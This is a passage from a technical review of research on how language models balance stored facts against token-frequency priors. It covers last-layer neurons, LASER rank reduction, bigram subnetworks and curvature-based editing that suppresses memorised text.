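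### Neurons that act through frequency

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons in the last MLP layer that change the output mainly by favouring or penalising common tokens. They defined a frequency direction $v$ with one entry for each token in the vocabulary $V$:

$$v_w = \log \mathrm{freq}(w) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w'} \log \mathrm{freq}(w')$$

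This is a direction among the logits, not in the residual stream. Adding $t$ times $v$ to the logits changes the probabilities in a simple way:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\,\mathrm{freq}(w)^t$$

A positive $t$ favours common tokens and a negative $t$ favours rare ones.

The researchers tested each neuron by ablating it twice. The first time, they fixed its response at its average and measured how much the loss changed, ignoring whether it rose or fell. The second time, they also restored the part of the logits that lies along the frequency direction:

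$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{ablated}} + \frac{(\ell_{\text{intact}} - \ell_{\text{ablated}}) \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

Any remaining change in loss can't be due to a shift along that direction. For example, if the average change falls from 0.010 to 0.004 (invented numbers), 60% of the neuron's effect depends on frequency.

Token-frequency neurons were first found in Pythia 410M. They also exist in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, where about 60% of their effect depends on frequency in the clearest cases.

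When Pythia 410M's next-token prediction is uncertain, its output tends to be closer to the token frequencies of its training text. Neuron 417 in the last layer moves the output toward those frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so lowering their probabilities brings the output closer to their true frequencies.

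On ordinary text, stronger activity in neuron 417 usually makes the model less confident by spreading probability over more tokens. The neuron also becomes more active on text that repeats an earlier passage, but there it makes the model more confident. The effect of turning the neuron off would therefore depend on the prompt.

The last MLP layer also contains entropy neurons, which lower confidence in another way, by lengthening the final vector in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero. The normalisation step then scales the whole vector down, which brings the logits closer together while mostly preserving their order. In GPT-2 small, entropy neurons affect the distance between the prediction and the token frequencies more than the token-frequency neurons do. The fixed vector that Kobayashi and colleagues studied may explain this. The model adds that vector after the rescaling,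 so its boost to common tokens stays the same while everything that depends on the prompt shrinks.

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ran similar ablations on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that about 1% of neurons in the last MLP layer had an unusually large effect on the loss for rare tokens, but no comparable group stood out for common tokens. The rare-token neurons tended to respond together but didn't form a separate module. The researchers measured only the size of the change in loss, not its direction, so the results don't show which neurons help the model predict rare tokens. They also didn't test factual recall. Many names contain rare tokens, so ablating these neurons could damage the recall of those names as well as change the frequency prior.

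### What the last layer does to the capital

Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small shifts its predictions toward common words on the same prompts they used to trace how it retrieves capitals. The capital's probability, read with the logit lens, falls sharply in the last layer. Ablating that layer's attention heads one at a time didn't stop the drop, so many heads probably contribute.

Most of these heads attend to the first token of the prompt and copy something from it to the last position, although researchers often regard such heads as inactive. Some add tokens like "the", "and" and a comma, while others add letters or fragments of words. Lv and colleagues made every position in this layer attend only to itself, which stopped the heads from copying anything from the first token.

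They then looked at the last MLP layer with the same regression that they had used for MLP10. The intercept, the part of the output that is the same for every prompt, pointed in nearly the same direction as a frequency-weighted average of all the token vectors:

$$\bar{u} = \sum_w \mathrm{freq}(w)\, u_w$$

The cosine similarity was 0.933. The researchers subtracted the intercept from the residual stream, which undid part of what the MLP layer had added. The table gives the capital's average probability.

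| Change to the last layer | After the heads | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Heads attend only to their own position | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| The same, with the MLP intercept subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

Lv and colleagues report that the two changes together make the right answer nearly five times as likely. The fact was evidently available before the last layer, so a low final probability is poor evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

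It is less certain how much of the gain comes from removing frequent words. With the changed attention, a head at the last position can add only a transformed copy of the vector already there, and that vector already favours the capital. Some heads may therefore have promoted the capital as well as no longer promoting "the".

The evidence about the MLP layer is also mixed. A vector close to the average token may raise many logits together, which has little effect on the probabilities, so the relevant test is whether the intercept points away from the capital and toward the average. In the plane containing the capital and average vectors, the intercept's cosine with that direction was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large, but relatively small in GPT-2 small. A random direction in that plane would score 0.661 or more about a quarter of the time. Lv and colleagues call their account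 of the last MLP layer "anecdotal" because they could test its link with token frequencies only in GPT-2 models.

The last layer also lowered the right answer's probability in OPT-1.3B, and in GPT-2 small when the task was to name a product's developer. Both changes helped in those cases too. In Llama-2-7B, however, the last layer's heads raised the capital's probability, while the last MLP layer still lowered it. Only one of those heads attended mostly to the first token. The heads' role may therefore be specific to certain models.

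### Why lowering the right answer can reduce the loss

Training penalises a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty grows quickly as $p$ approaches zero. Suppose a model's first choice is right in 60% of similar contexts. If the model always gives that choice a probability of 0.95, its average loss is at least 1.23, and most of that comes from the 40% of cases where the choice is wrong. At a probability of 0.6, the average loss could be as low as 0.67.

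The model has to assign the remaining probability to other tokens, and dividing it by token frequency is a sensible default. If a model spreads 0.4 evenly over the other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, "the" gets about 0.000008, and the loss is 11.7 when "the" comes next. If the model instead spreads it in proportion to frequency and "the" makes up 4% of the text, "the" gets 0.016 and the loss is 4.1.

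Lv and colleagues call this an "anti-overconfidence mechanism", but a low probability for "Paris" needn't reflect uncertainty about the fact. In real text, "The capital of France is" may continue with "a", "not" or "located", so a model that always gave "Paris" a probability near one would predict text badly. When Lv and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, which make clear that a city's name should follow, the capital's probability fell less in the last layer.

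Chat training also makes models more confident about capitals, possibly by changing the components that regulate confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons before and after such training. It identified mostly the same neurons both times, and their weights had changed little, so the paper concludes that they can't explain the difference in confidence. It didn't examine token-frequency neurons.

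### Turning the prior down without losing the fact

The last-layer experiments come closer to separating a prior from recall than the ablations of relation heads do. When Lv and colleagues weakened the pull toward common words, the right answer became more likely. Saynova and colleagues did roughly the reverse in GPT-2 XL by using attention knockout to block the subject, which damaged recall far more than generic continuations. Together these results resemble a double dissociation, but they come from different models, and Lv and colleagues measured the capital's probability without separately measuring the prior.

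The components that Lv and colleagues changed also do more than encode a prior. Stolfo and colleagues found that neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong. Weakening such neurons could raise the model's confidence in a wrong guess about an unfamiliar country, just as it raises the model's confidence in "Paris". The 15 well-known countries in Lv and colleagues' dataset can't show how often this would happen.

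Reducing the token-frequency prior could also change the top answer, but not always for the better. In the invented example about Nigeria, the model gave Lagos a probability of 0.35 and Abuja 0.20. If "Lagos" is four times as common as "Abuja" in the training text, moving the logits along the frequency direction with $t = -0.5$ halves the ratio of Lagos's probability to Abuja's, which puts Abuja ahead. The same change would also favour Abuja when the prompt asks for Nigeria's largest city, which is Lagos.

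## Does removing associations with common words uncover the fact?

Lv and colleagues weakened GPT-2 small's bias toward common words by changing its last layer's output on each prompt. Deleting part of a weight matrix is more permanent. In some models, deleting most of one matrix in a late MLP layer makes factual answers more accurate, apparently because the model stops answering with common words like "the".

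### Cutting down one matrix

Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces. For an input vector $x$,

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along another direction, $u_i$. Keeping only the $k$ pieces with the largest singular values gives the closest approximation to $W$ possible with $k$ pieces.

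LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) introduced in *The Truth is in There*, does this to one matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The researchers tried the MLP matrices in every layer, removing different numbers of pieces. They used a fifth of the data to choose the best edit for each task and tested that edit on the rest. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the best edit kept only 1% of the pieces (about 40 of 4,096) in the first matrix of the last MLP layer.

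| Accuracy before and after LASER | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Questions from Wikidata | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| HotPotQA (longer answers) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

The scoring probably explains part of GPT-J's gain on CounterFact. GPT-J had to give the answer as its next token, so "the" counted as wrong even if the right answer would have followed. Llama 2 could give the answer anywhere in up to ten tokens, and it gained only 2 points. But GPT-J also had ten tokens on the Wikidata questions and gained 14 points there, so the edit does more than remove a first word like "the".

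The choice of layer matters. In GPT-J, cutting down early MLP layers made CounterFact predictions worse, and the benefits began around layer 20 of 28. Large cuts to the attention matrices did little harm but also gave little improvement. A later search in *Compress to Impress* (2025) again picked GPT-J's last layer for CounterFact. But for a task about judging claims true or false, it picked layer 6, where Sharma and colleagues had picked layer 24.

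Sharma and colleagues also counted the documents in GPT-J's training data that mention both the subject and the answer. Accuracy rose most for facts with few such documents. When the model has learned a fact weakly, a common word is more likely to outrank the answer, so suppressing that word helps more. The model may also have made more errors on rare facts, leaving more to correct.

When removing associations with common words corrects a model's answer, the model may be guessing rather than recalling the fact. Saynova and colleagues flagged 42% of GPT-2 XL's correct CounterFact completions as possible guesses from the prompt or the subject's name. Once "the" no longer ranks first, either such a guess or a stored fact can take its place, and the LASER experiments don't distinguish between the two.

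### What the removed pieces predict

To see what they had deleted, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the small pieces of the matrix, on questions it had answered correctly only after the edit. The model gave either common words, such as "a" and "of", or wrong answers of the right type. The small pieces therefore seem to carry something like a relation prior as well as a preference for common words.

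The researchers suggest that the large and small pieces favour different answers, and that the model outputs a common word when both are present. As an invented example, suppose the large pieces add 4 to the logit of "Spain" and 3 to that of "the", while the small pieces add 4 to "Portugal" and 3 to "the". "The" then has the highest total, 6, although neither set of pieces ranks it first. In the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues describe, by contrast, the right answer comes out on top because two sources both support it.

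The contributions of the small pieces don't simply add up, because the edit to GPT-J changes the matrix that determines how strongly each neuron responds, and a nonlinear function comes between that matrix and the layer's output. The predictions from the small pieces alone may therefore differ from what those pieces contribute in the full model.

The removed components aren't just noise, since removing them raised GPT-J's perplexity on general text from 4.8 to 5.0. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that in some MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values does more damage than removing a tenth from the middle of the range.

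The parts of the matrix that remain after it is cut down probably don't hold most of the facts. Sharma and colleagues found that removing the whole last MLP layer could still work better than leaving its matrix intact, although cutting down the matrix worked best. Most of the information about the answer must therefore reach that layer from elsewhere in the network.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. On 160 factual prompts, the layer's neurons alone put the right token in the top ten only 18 times, mostly when the wording left few options, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For the prompt about France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh also zeroed the 20 neurons in this layer ranked highest by a standard attribution method for storing a fact. The right answer's probability rose by 8 percentage points on average, because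 these neurons push the prediction toward words like "the" and "in".

### "Madrid is located in"

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, applied LASER to Pythia-1B, again keeping about 1% of the pieces of the first matrix in the last MLP layer. The table gives the model's probabilities for the token after "Madrid is located in". The last row and column are calculated from their numbers.

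| Next token | Full model | Edited model | Edited ÷ full |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 3.8 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 1.9 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 2.2 |
| All other tokens | 0.309 | 0.581 | 1.9 |

Lowering the probability of "the" and "a" leaves more for the other tokens. If the edit did nothing else, each of them would become about 2.2 times as likely. "Spain" became 3.8 times as likely, so the edit also raised it relative to the other continuations. This is better evidence that the edit uncovered a fact than the fall in "the" is, but "Spain" would rise in the same way if the model only associated it with Madrid because the two words often occur together.

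The full model also recalled the country. It continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", while the edited model wrote just "Spain". Madrid is in central Spain, so the longer answer is wrong about the region, but "the" was a good next word. The full model also gives "Spain" directly if the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of". The edit therefore changes the kind of answer from a description of a place to its name, and a test that accepts only the name will count this as better recall.

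Chen, Bruna and Bietti repeated the edit on 20 more facts in three Pythia models, each time in the last layer, and the right answers again became more likely relative to "the". But all 20 prompts end in a preposition, which makes "the" a likely next word, and nearly all concern famous places. Some have more than one correct answer, such as "The Andes Mountains extend through", where the expected answer is Chile but Peru would also be correct. The prompts don't include cases like Nigeria's capital, where suppressing "the" could raise the wrong answer, Lagos, as much as the right one, Abuja.

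Solved examples in a prompt also show the model what kind of answer to give, which may be why the edit helps less when there are more examples. Chen, Bruna and Bietti tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using edits to a late MLP layer and prompts whose examples included worked reasoning.

| GSM8K accuracy before and after the edit | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
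|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

All three models improved with one or two examples and got worse with four or eight.

### A model trained on noise

Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a small model on data where they knew which token was noise, because in ordinary text it is hard to tell when "the" is a mistake. The model has two layers, each with attention and an MLP, and a vocabulary of 65 characters plus one noise token.

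Each sequence has one correct character, chosen at random. Whenever a fixed trigger character appears, the next token is either that correct character or the noise token, with equal probability. If the trigger is q and the noise is #, a sequence might contain "q b", later "q #", and end in "q", where the correct continuation is "b". The model can predict the noise from the last token alone, but it can find "b" only by looking back through the sequence.

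The trained model predicted the noise about half the time, as it should. When the researchers removed the second MLP layer, the model gave the correct character a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had learned to attend to the correct characters that followed earlier triggers and to ignore the noise.

The result depends on the architecture. Dropping the first MLP layer instead of the second made the noise more likely. When the second MLP was a single linear map, dropping either MLP helped, but dropping the first helped more. In a model with no MLP layers, the attention weights had to store the noise as well, and cutting down one of their matrices helped only a little.

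The correct character in this experiment also differs from a stored fact because it changes with every sequence. No MLP layer could have stored it, whereas "Spain" has to come from the weights. Chen, Bruna and Bietti still group factual recall with copying from the prompt, because both require more than the last token. The experiment shows that an MLP layer can hold a removable tendency to predict a generic token, but it can't show that removing the layer would leave facts intact.

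### Why the MLP layer learns the noise first

The researchers explain this division of labour with a simpler model that has one linear MLP layer and one attention layer, with all weights starting at zero. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary tokens, $\alpha$ the probability of noise after the trigger, and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one training step, the noise token's lead over the next-highest logit is roughly

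$$\text{from the MLP: } \eta\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{from attention: } \frac{\eta\alpha}{N}$$

The MLP layer reads only the last token, which is always the trigger, so every noisy example pushes the same association in the same direction. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal because any particular token makes up only about $1/N$ of the average. With 65 ordinary tokens and noise half the time, the lead is about $0.5\eta$ for the MLP and $0.008\eta$ for attention. Attention also needs a number of examples proportional to $N$ before its signal stands out from chance variation, while the MLP needs far fewer.

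Once the MLP layer predicts the noise, the remaining errors train attention to find the correct token. This second part of the argument is less secure for real language, because one of the paper's derivations assumes that the noise token is rarer overall than the ordinary tokens, and "the" is the most common word in English. The researchers note that the result would reverse if the noise token were more common.

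Pythia's checkpoints show a similar order of learning. After about 10 training steps, "the" was among the top predictions following 30 prepositions. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Pythia-1B predicted "the" until about step 1,000 and began to prefer the right name only after step 2,000. For "Madrid is located in", it learned to predict "the" early and "Spain" later.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied over 1,400 checkpoints, including some from models that aren't transformers. They found that predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then that of word pairs and longer sequences. However, their test sentences had no capitalised words after the first, so they contained almost no names and can't show when models learn facts.

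### Why this doesn't conflict with facts in MLP layers

Late MLP layers could hold habits like "in the" without contradicting causal tracing, which points to MLP layers as the place where models look up facts. That lookup happens at the subject's tokens, in early and middle layers, while LASER's gains on factual prompts come mostly from the last layers and concern the prediction at the last position.

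An MLP layer uses the same weights at every position, so editing Pythia's last layer also changes what the layer writes at "Madrid". This can't disturb the lookup, because no later attention head can read that output. Later heads can read the output of an early layer, so editing one can disturb the lookup, which would explain why such edits made GPT-J worse.

Which layer is involved also matters at the position where the model produces its answer. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a signal from middle MLP layers (12–18 in a Llama model) that is high for names, numbers and answers but near zero for function words. The signal stays fairly high when the model makes up a fact, so it reflects the kind of word being produced more than whether the answer is true.

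### The weights behind next-word statistics

Other parts of the model besides the last layer also hold associations with common words, and some of them are much harder to remove. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the smallest set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They trained a mask that sets most of a model's weights to zero, optimising it so that the remaining weights would match bigram statistics. The mask left the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation weights intact.

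In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million of the 805 million maskable weights (0.17%) was enough to approximate bigram predictions. Its negative log probabilities had a correlation of 0.959 with those from bigram counts. The first MLP layer held the largest share of these weights. The subnetwork wrote text such as "the most of the most popular in the first time", in which each word plausibly follows the last but the text as a whole is meaningless.

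Removing the bigram subnetwork from the full model made its output collapse into a single frequent token, repeated over and over, so the removal did not isolate factual recall from common word associations. Removing the same number of random weights, distributed the same way across layers, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer turns a representation of the current token into one closer to a prediction of the next token, and that the subnetwork reproduces much of this step. Later layers build on the result, so deleting these weights damages far more than bigram statistics.

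It is also unclear how much of the bigram information is in the masked weights. When Chang and Bergen randomised everything except the embeddings and the unembedding, they still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, though it was not sparse. A single linear map from Pythia 1B's embeddings reached 0.936. The tuned lens also fits a linear map, so this result weakens the lens evidence that early layers really favour common words. Trained embeddings seem to contain much of what a model needs to predict common continuations, and the model uses those same embeddings to represent "Madrid" and "Spain".

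## Can the weights that hold facts be told apart from the rest?

Deleting the bigram subnetwork from Pythia 1B ruined all of the model's output, because the later layers build on that subnetwork. Deleting a fact about who runs a particular company should leave most other output intact, since almost nothing else in the training text depends on it. One way to look for the weights that hold facts is therefore to measure how many training examples depend on each part of a weight matrix. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire do roughly this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

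### Curvature for one example and for many

Curvature measures how sharply a model's loss bends upward as its weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}h\varepsilon^2$.

Earlier research measured curvature one training example at a time. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024) proposed using it to measure how far an image model had memorised a picture, and varied the picture instead of the weights. The loss on a memorised example tends to be sharply curved because a small disturbance is enough to break the memory, while examples that fit a general pattern tolerate more disturbance.

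A direction in the weights that is sharp for one example can be flat when curvature is averaged over many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one example in 100,000 and zero for the rest, while a second has a curvature of 1 for every example. The first direction is a thousand times as sharp as the second for that one example, but its average curvature is only 0.01, a hundredth of the second's.

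A flat direction is thus one that few examples use, whatever they use it for. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, associates low curvature with "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns". A direction used only for a grammatical construction that appears once in a million sentences would look flat too.

### Sorting a matrix by curvature

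A model with billions of weights has far too many pairs of weights for anyone to compute the curvature exactly. The Goodfire researchers use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs two statistics for each matrix $W$. One is how the input vectors $a$ vary over ordinary text, and the other is how the gradients $g$ vary, where a gradient records how the loss would respond to a small change in the matrix's output:

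$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

Let $v_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. A large $\mu_j$ means that inputs often have a large component along $v_j$, and a large $\lambda_i$ means that the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along $u_i$. The matrix is then a sum of pieces, each of which reads one input direction and writes one output direction:

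$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of piece $(i,j)$ to the matrix moves the output by $\varepsilon\,(v_j \cdot a)$ along $u_i$, so the loss on that token changes by about $\varepsilon\,(v_j \cdot a)(u_i \cdot g)$. The average square of this change is $\varepsilon^2$ times the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ if inputs and gradients vary independently, as K-FAC assumes. When the "correct" next tokens are sampled from the model's own predictions, the average squared slope of the loss equals its average curvature. The method therefore needs only unlabeled text, and the researchers used about 20 million tokens.

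The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. This resembles LASER's truncation of a matrix, but LASER ranks pieces by their size in the matrix, while K-FAC ranks them by their curvature on ordinary text.

### What the edit removes

The researchers edited OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They changed two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 (of 32) and kept 60% of the curvature. Choosing the layers required labels, because they searched for the combination that best suppressed passages the model was known to recite. They then tested that combination on other passages.

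The table gives some of the results. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| PopQA (facts of varying popularity) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
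| Relations, such as a country's capital | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
| TriviaQA with the Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

By the paper's grouping, the edited model kept 3–16% of its original performance on verbatim recitation, 66–74% on mathematics, 74–86% on closed-book facts, 93–99% on open-book question answering and 95–106% on logical reasoning. The cleanest comparison is TriviaQA, where accuracy fell by 13 points when the model had to remember the answer and by 4 points when the answer was in the prompt, so trouble understanding the question can't account for most of the closed-book loss.

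The edit also raised the model's perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8, so it somewhat harms ordinary prediction. Recitation can also be suppressed without using curvature. Truncating matrices by singular value at a different layer cut recitation to 3.0% and 17.5% on the two sets of passages, with a similar perplexity.

Reciting a passage and recalling a fact are different abilities, and recitation is easier to disrupt because one wrong token breaks an exact match. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) searches for the connections in a small model that control whether it continues a memorised Wikipedia passage. The circuits that stopped recitation also worked on code and emails, while those that started it were more specific to one kind of text. An intervention may therefore stop recitation by disrupting a general step,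 without changing what the model has stored about each passage. This may also help explain why suppression spreads so well to passages the method wasn't given.

The same worry applies to facts. In the studies that traced factual recall, the model looked up facts at the subject's tokens in early and middle layers. By layers 23–25 of a 32-layer model, the subject's vector may already contain the answer, so the edit may damage the extraction of the fact or a later step that strengthens it. The fall in accuracy shows that recall depends on the low-curvature pieces of these layers, but not that the facts are stored there.

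### What is left when a memory goes

The Goodfire researchers ran a more controlled experiment on image classifiers. They trained one classifier with random labels on 10% of its pictures. It could learn these labels only by memorising each picture. Before the edit, it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it relied on general patterns instead, giving the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures also rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

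For those pictures the general pattern was right and the memory was wrong, but with facts the memory is often right and the general pattern wrong. If a model's memory that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria competes with a general tendency to name big, famous cities, removing the memory should make "Lagos" more likely. One famous text in the paper's comparison of outputs fits this. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, the edited 7B model still produced "Privet Drive" but added "London", which isn't in the original. The edited 1B model replaced the street with a village called Barnsley. Other famous texts don't fit. Both edited models still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, and given "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, both only repeated the phrase.

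These are only a few continuations, so to test the idea properly, researchers would have to check whether the edited model's wrong answers move toward the most common objects for each relation. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues report accuracy on the relations, which falls by the same amount whether the model wrongly answers "Lagos" or produces nonsense.

### Not a clean split between memory and reasoning

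The edited model still had most of its facts. For example, it completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although it then repeated the sentence, whereas the unedited model went on to describe the city. The separation was therefore much less clean than some press coverage suggested. Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, wrote that the research showed "a clear separation" of memorisation and reasoning.

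The edit didn't fully erase the memories either. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average stretch of memorised text that the edited model reproduced rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some to resurface with further training. Goodfire calls the edit "heavy-handed" and says the abilities lie on a spectrum.

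The edit harmed some kinds of reasoning more than others. On a set of 27 difficult tasks, accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects, while scores on most logic puzzles changed little. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers can't tell whether the model had memorised such sums or whether arithmetic needs precise mechanisms that little other text uses, because both would produce low curvature.

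Even in the activations, memorised text and other text differ only in degree, since both activate directions across the whole range of curvature. At the input to one late MLP layer, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, and other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a double dissociation, but it also separates recall from reasoning. It used 30 prompts of each type on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the components associated with recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling those associated with reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. With 30 prompts, a drop of 15 points is four or five questions. The paper's summary puts reasoning in the later layers, but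 the layers that consistently favoured reasoning in its cross-validation were 1, 2 and 18. More importantly for factual recall, a model that guessed a capital from a relation prior would pass the recall test, so the study can't separate facts from priors. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Cao and colleagues) also looks for what governs the balance between reasoning and memory, but in the residual stream.

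### Why frequent facts survive

The edit's effect varied by relation, and this result bears most directly on facts and priors. Accuracy changed by only a few points for relations such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% of its original value for companies' chief executives.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues present this as an effect of frequency, but they ordered the relations by how well a linear map could read them out of an earlier OLMo model with different training data. That measure correlates with frequency but isn't the same thing.

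If frequency is the cause, the method itself probably explains why. The average curvature of a piece of the matrix depends on how much text uses it, so a fact that appears in many documents can give its own piece high curvature. The fact may also share a piece with other facts about the same relation. Pieces that support common continuations, like "the" after "in", should have high curvature for the same reason. An edit that keeps the high-curvature pieces would then keep frequent facts along with the general statistics of the language, and remove rare facts along with other rare patterns. Sorting weights this way would therefore separate common patterns from rare ones, but it would not separate factual recall from statistical priors.

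There are other explanations that don't require frequent facts to share directions with anything:

- A model may give the right answer to a frequent question by a wide margin, so that it stays first even after losing part of its support.
- Several parts of the network may each be enough to retrieve a frequent fact, and the edit touched only three layers.
- A famous city is a good guess for a country's largest city, whereas a relation prior is of little use in naming the head of a particular company.

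Removing random pieces with the same total effect on perplexity would help narrow down the explanation. If recall of rare facts fell just as much, the pattern would reflect how fragile those facts are rather than where they are stored. The 78% is also a relative figure, so the same absolute change looks larger when the original accuracy is low.

*CrispEdit* (2026) relies on the same geometry to change facts. It uses K-FAC to restrict edits to low-curvature directions, so that a new fact can be added with little damage to the model's other abilities. This shows which directions can be edited safely, but Hase and colleagues' results on editing are a reason not to infer that the old fact was stored there. *AI Engram* (2026) reports a method that can find the trace of a chosen memory in a trained network and erase a target concept while leaving the rest intact. The method requires choosing the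 concept first, so it doesn't provide a general way to tell facts from priors.

The number of rare facts to remove may also depend on the model's size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a larger model can learn parts of its training distribution that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited data. A small model may lack a rare fact altogether and have only the prior.

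### Relations that a linear map can read

The ordering of relations came from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They asked when a single linear map can stand in for everything a model does between representing a subject and predicting the object. The approximation, which Hernandez and colleagues had introduced earlier, is

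$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector at a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector at the last position. The matrix $W$ is the average rate at which $o$ changes with $s$ over eight example subjects, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Each relation has its own map. If the map fitted to Miles Davis and seven other musicians also works for Cat Stevens, the later layers must process different musicians in much the same way.

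The researchers tested each map by using it to calculate a change to one subject's vector that should make the model give another subject's object, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. The share of successful changes is the map's causality score. They computed it for 24 relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, including eight checkpoints from each OLMo model's training.

The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together in the training text. The correlations with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59) were weaker. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, the score was consistently over 0.9:

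| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject-object pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

It didn't matter when in training a relation reached the threshold. A relation frequent enough to pass it within the first 41 billion tokens usually had a good map by then. These counts are averages over a whole relation, so they don't imply that "Nigeria" and "Abuja" must appear together 1,000 times. A map learned mostly from famous countries may also work for a rarely mentioned one.

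Recall doesn't require a linear map. Given a few solved examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the map scored 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Rare facts like these may depend on steps particular to each subject, and a curvature-based edit would remove those steps first. At one point during training, though, the map for the country a food comes from scored 65% while the model's accuracy was 42%, so a shared way of reading out a relation can develop before the model gets most of the individual answers right.

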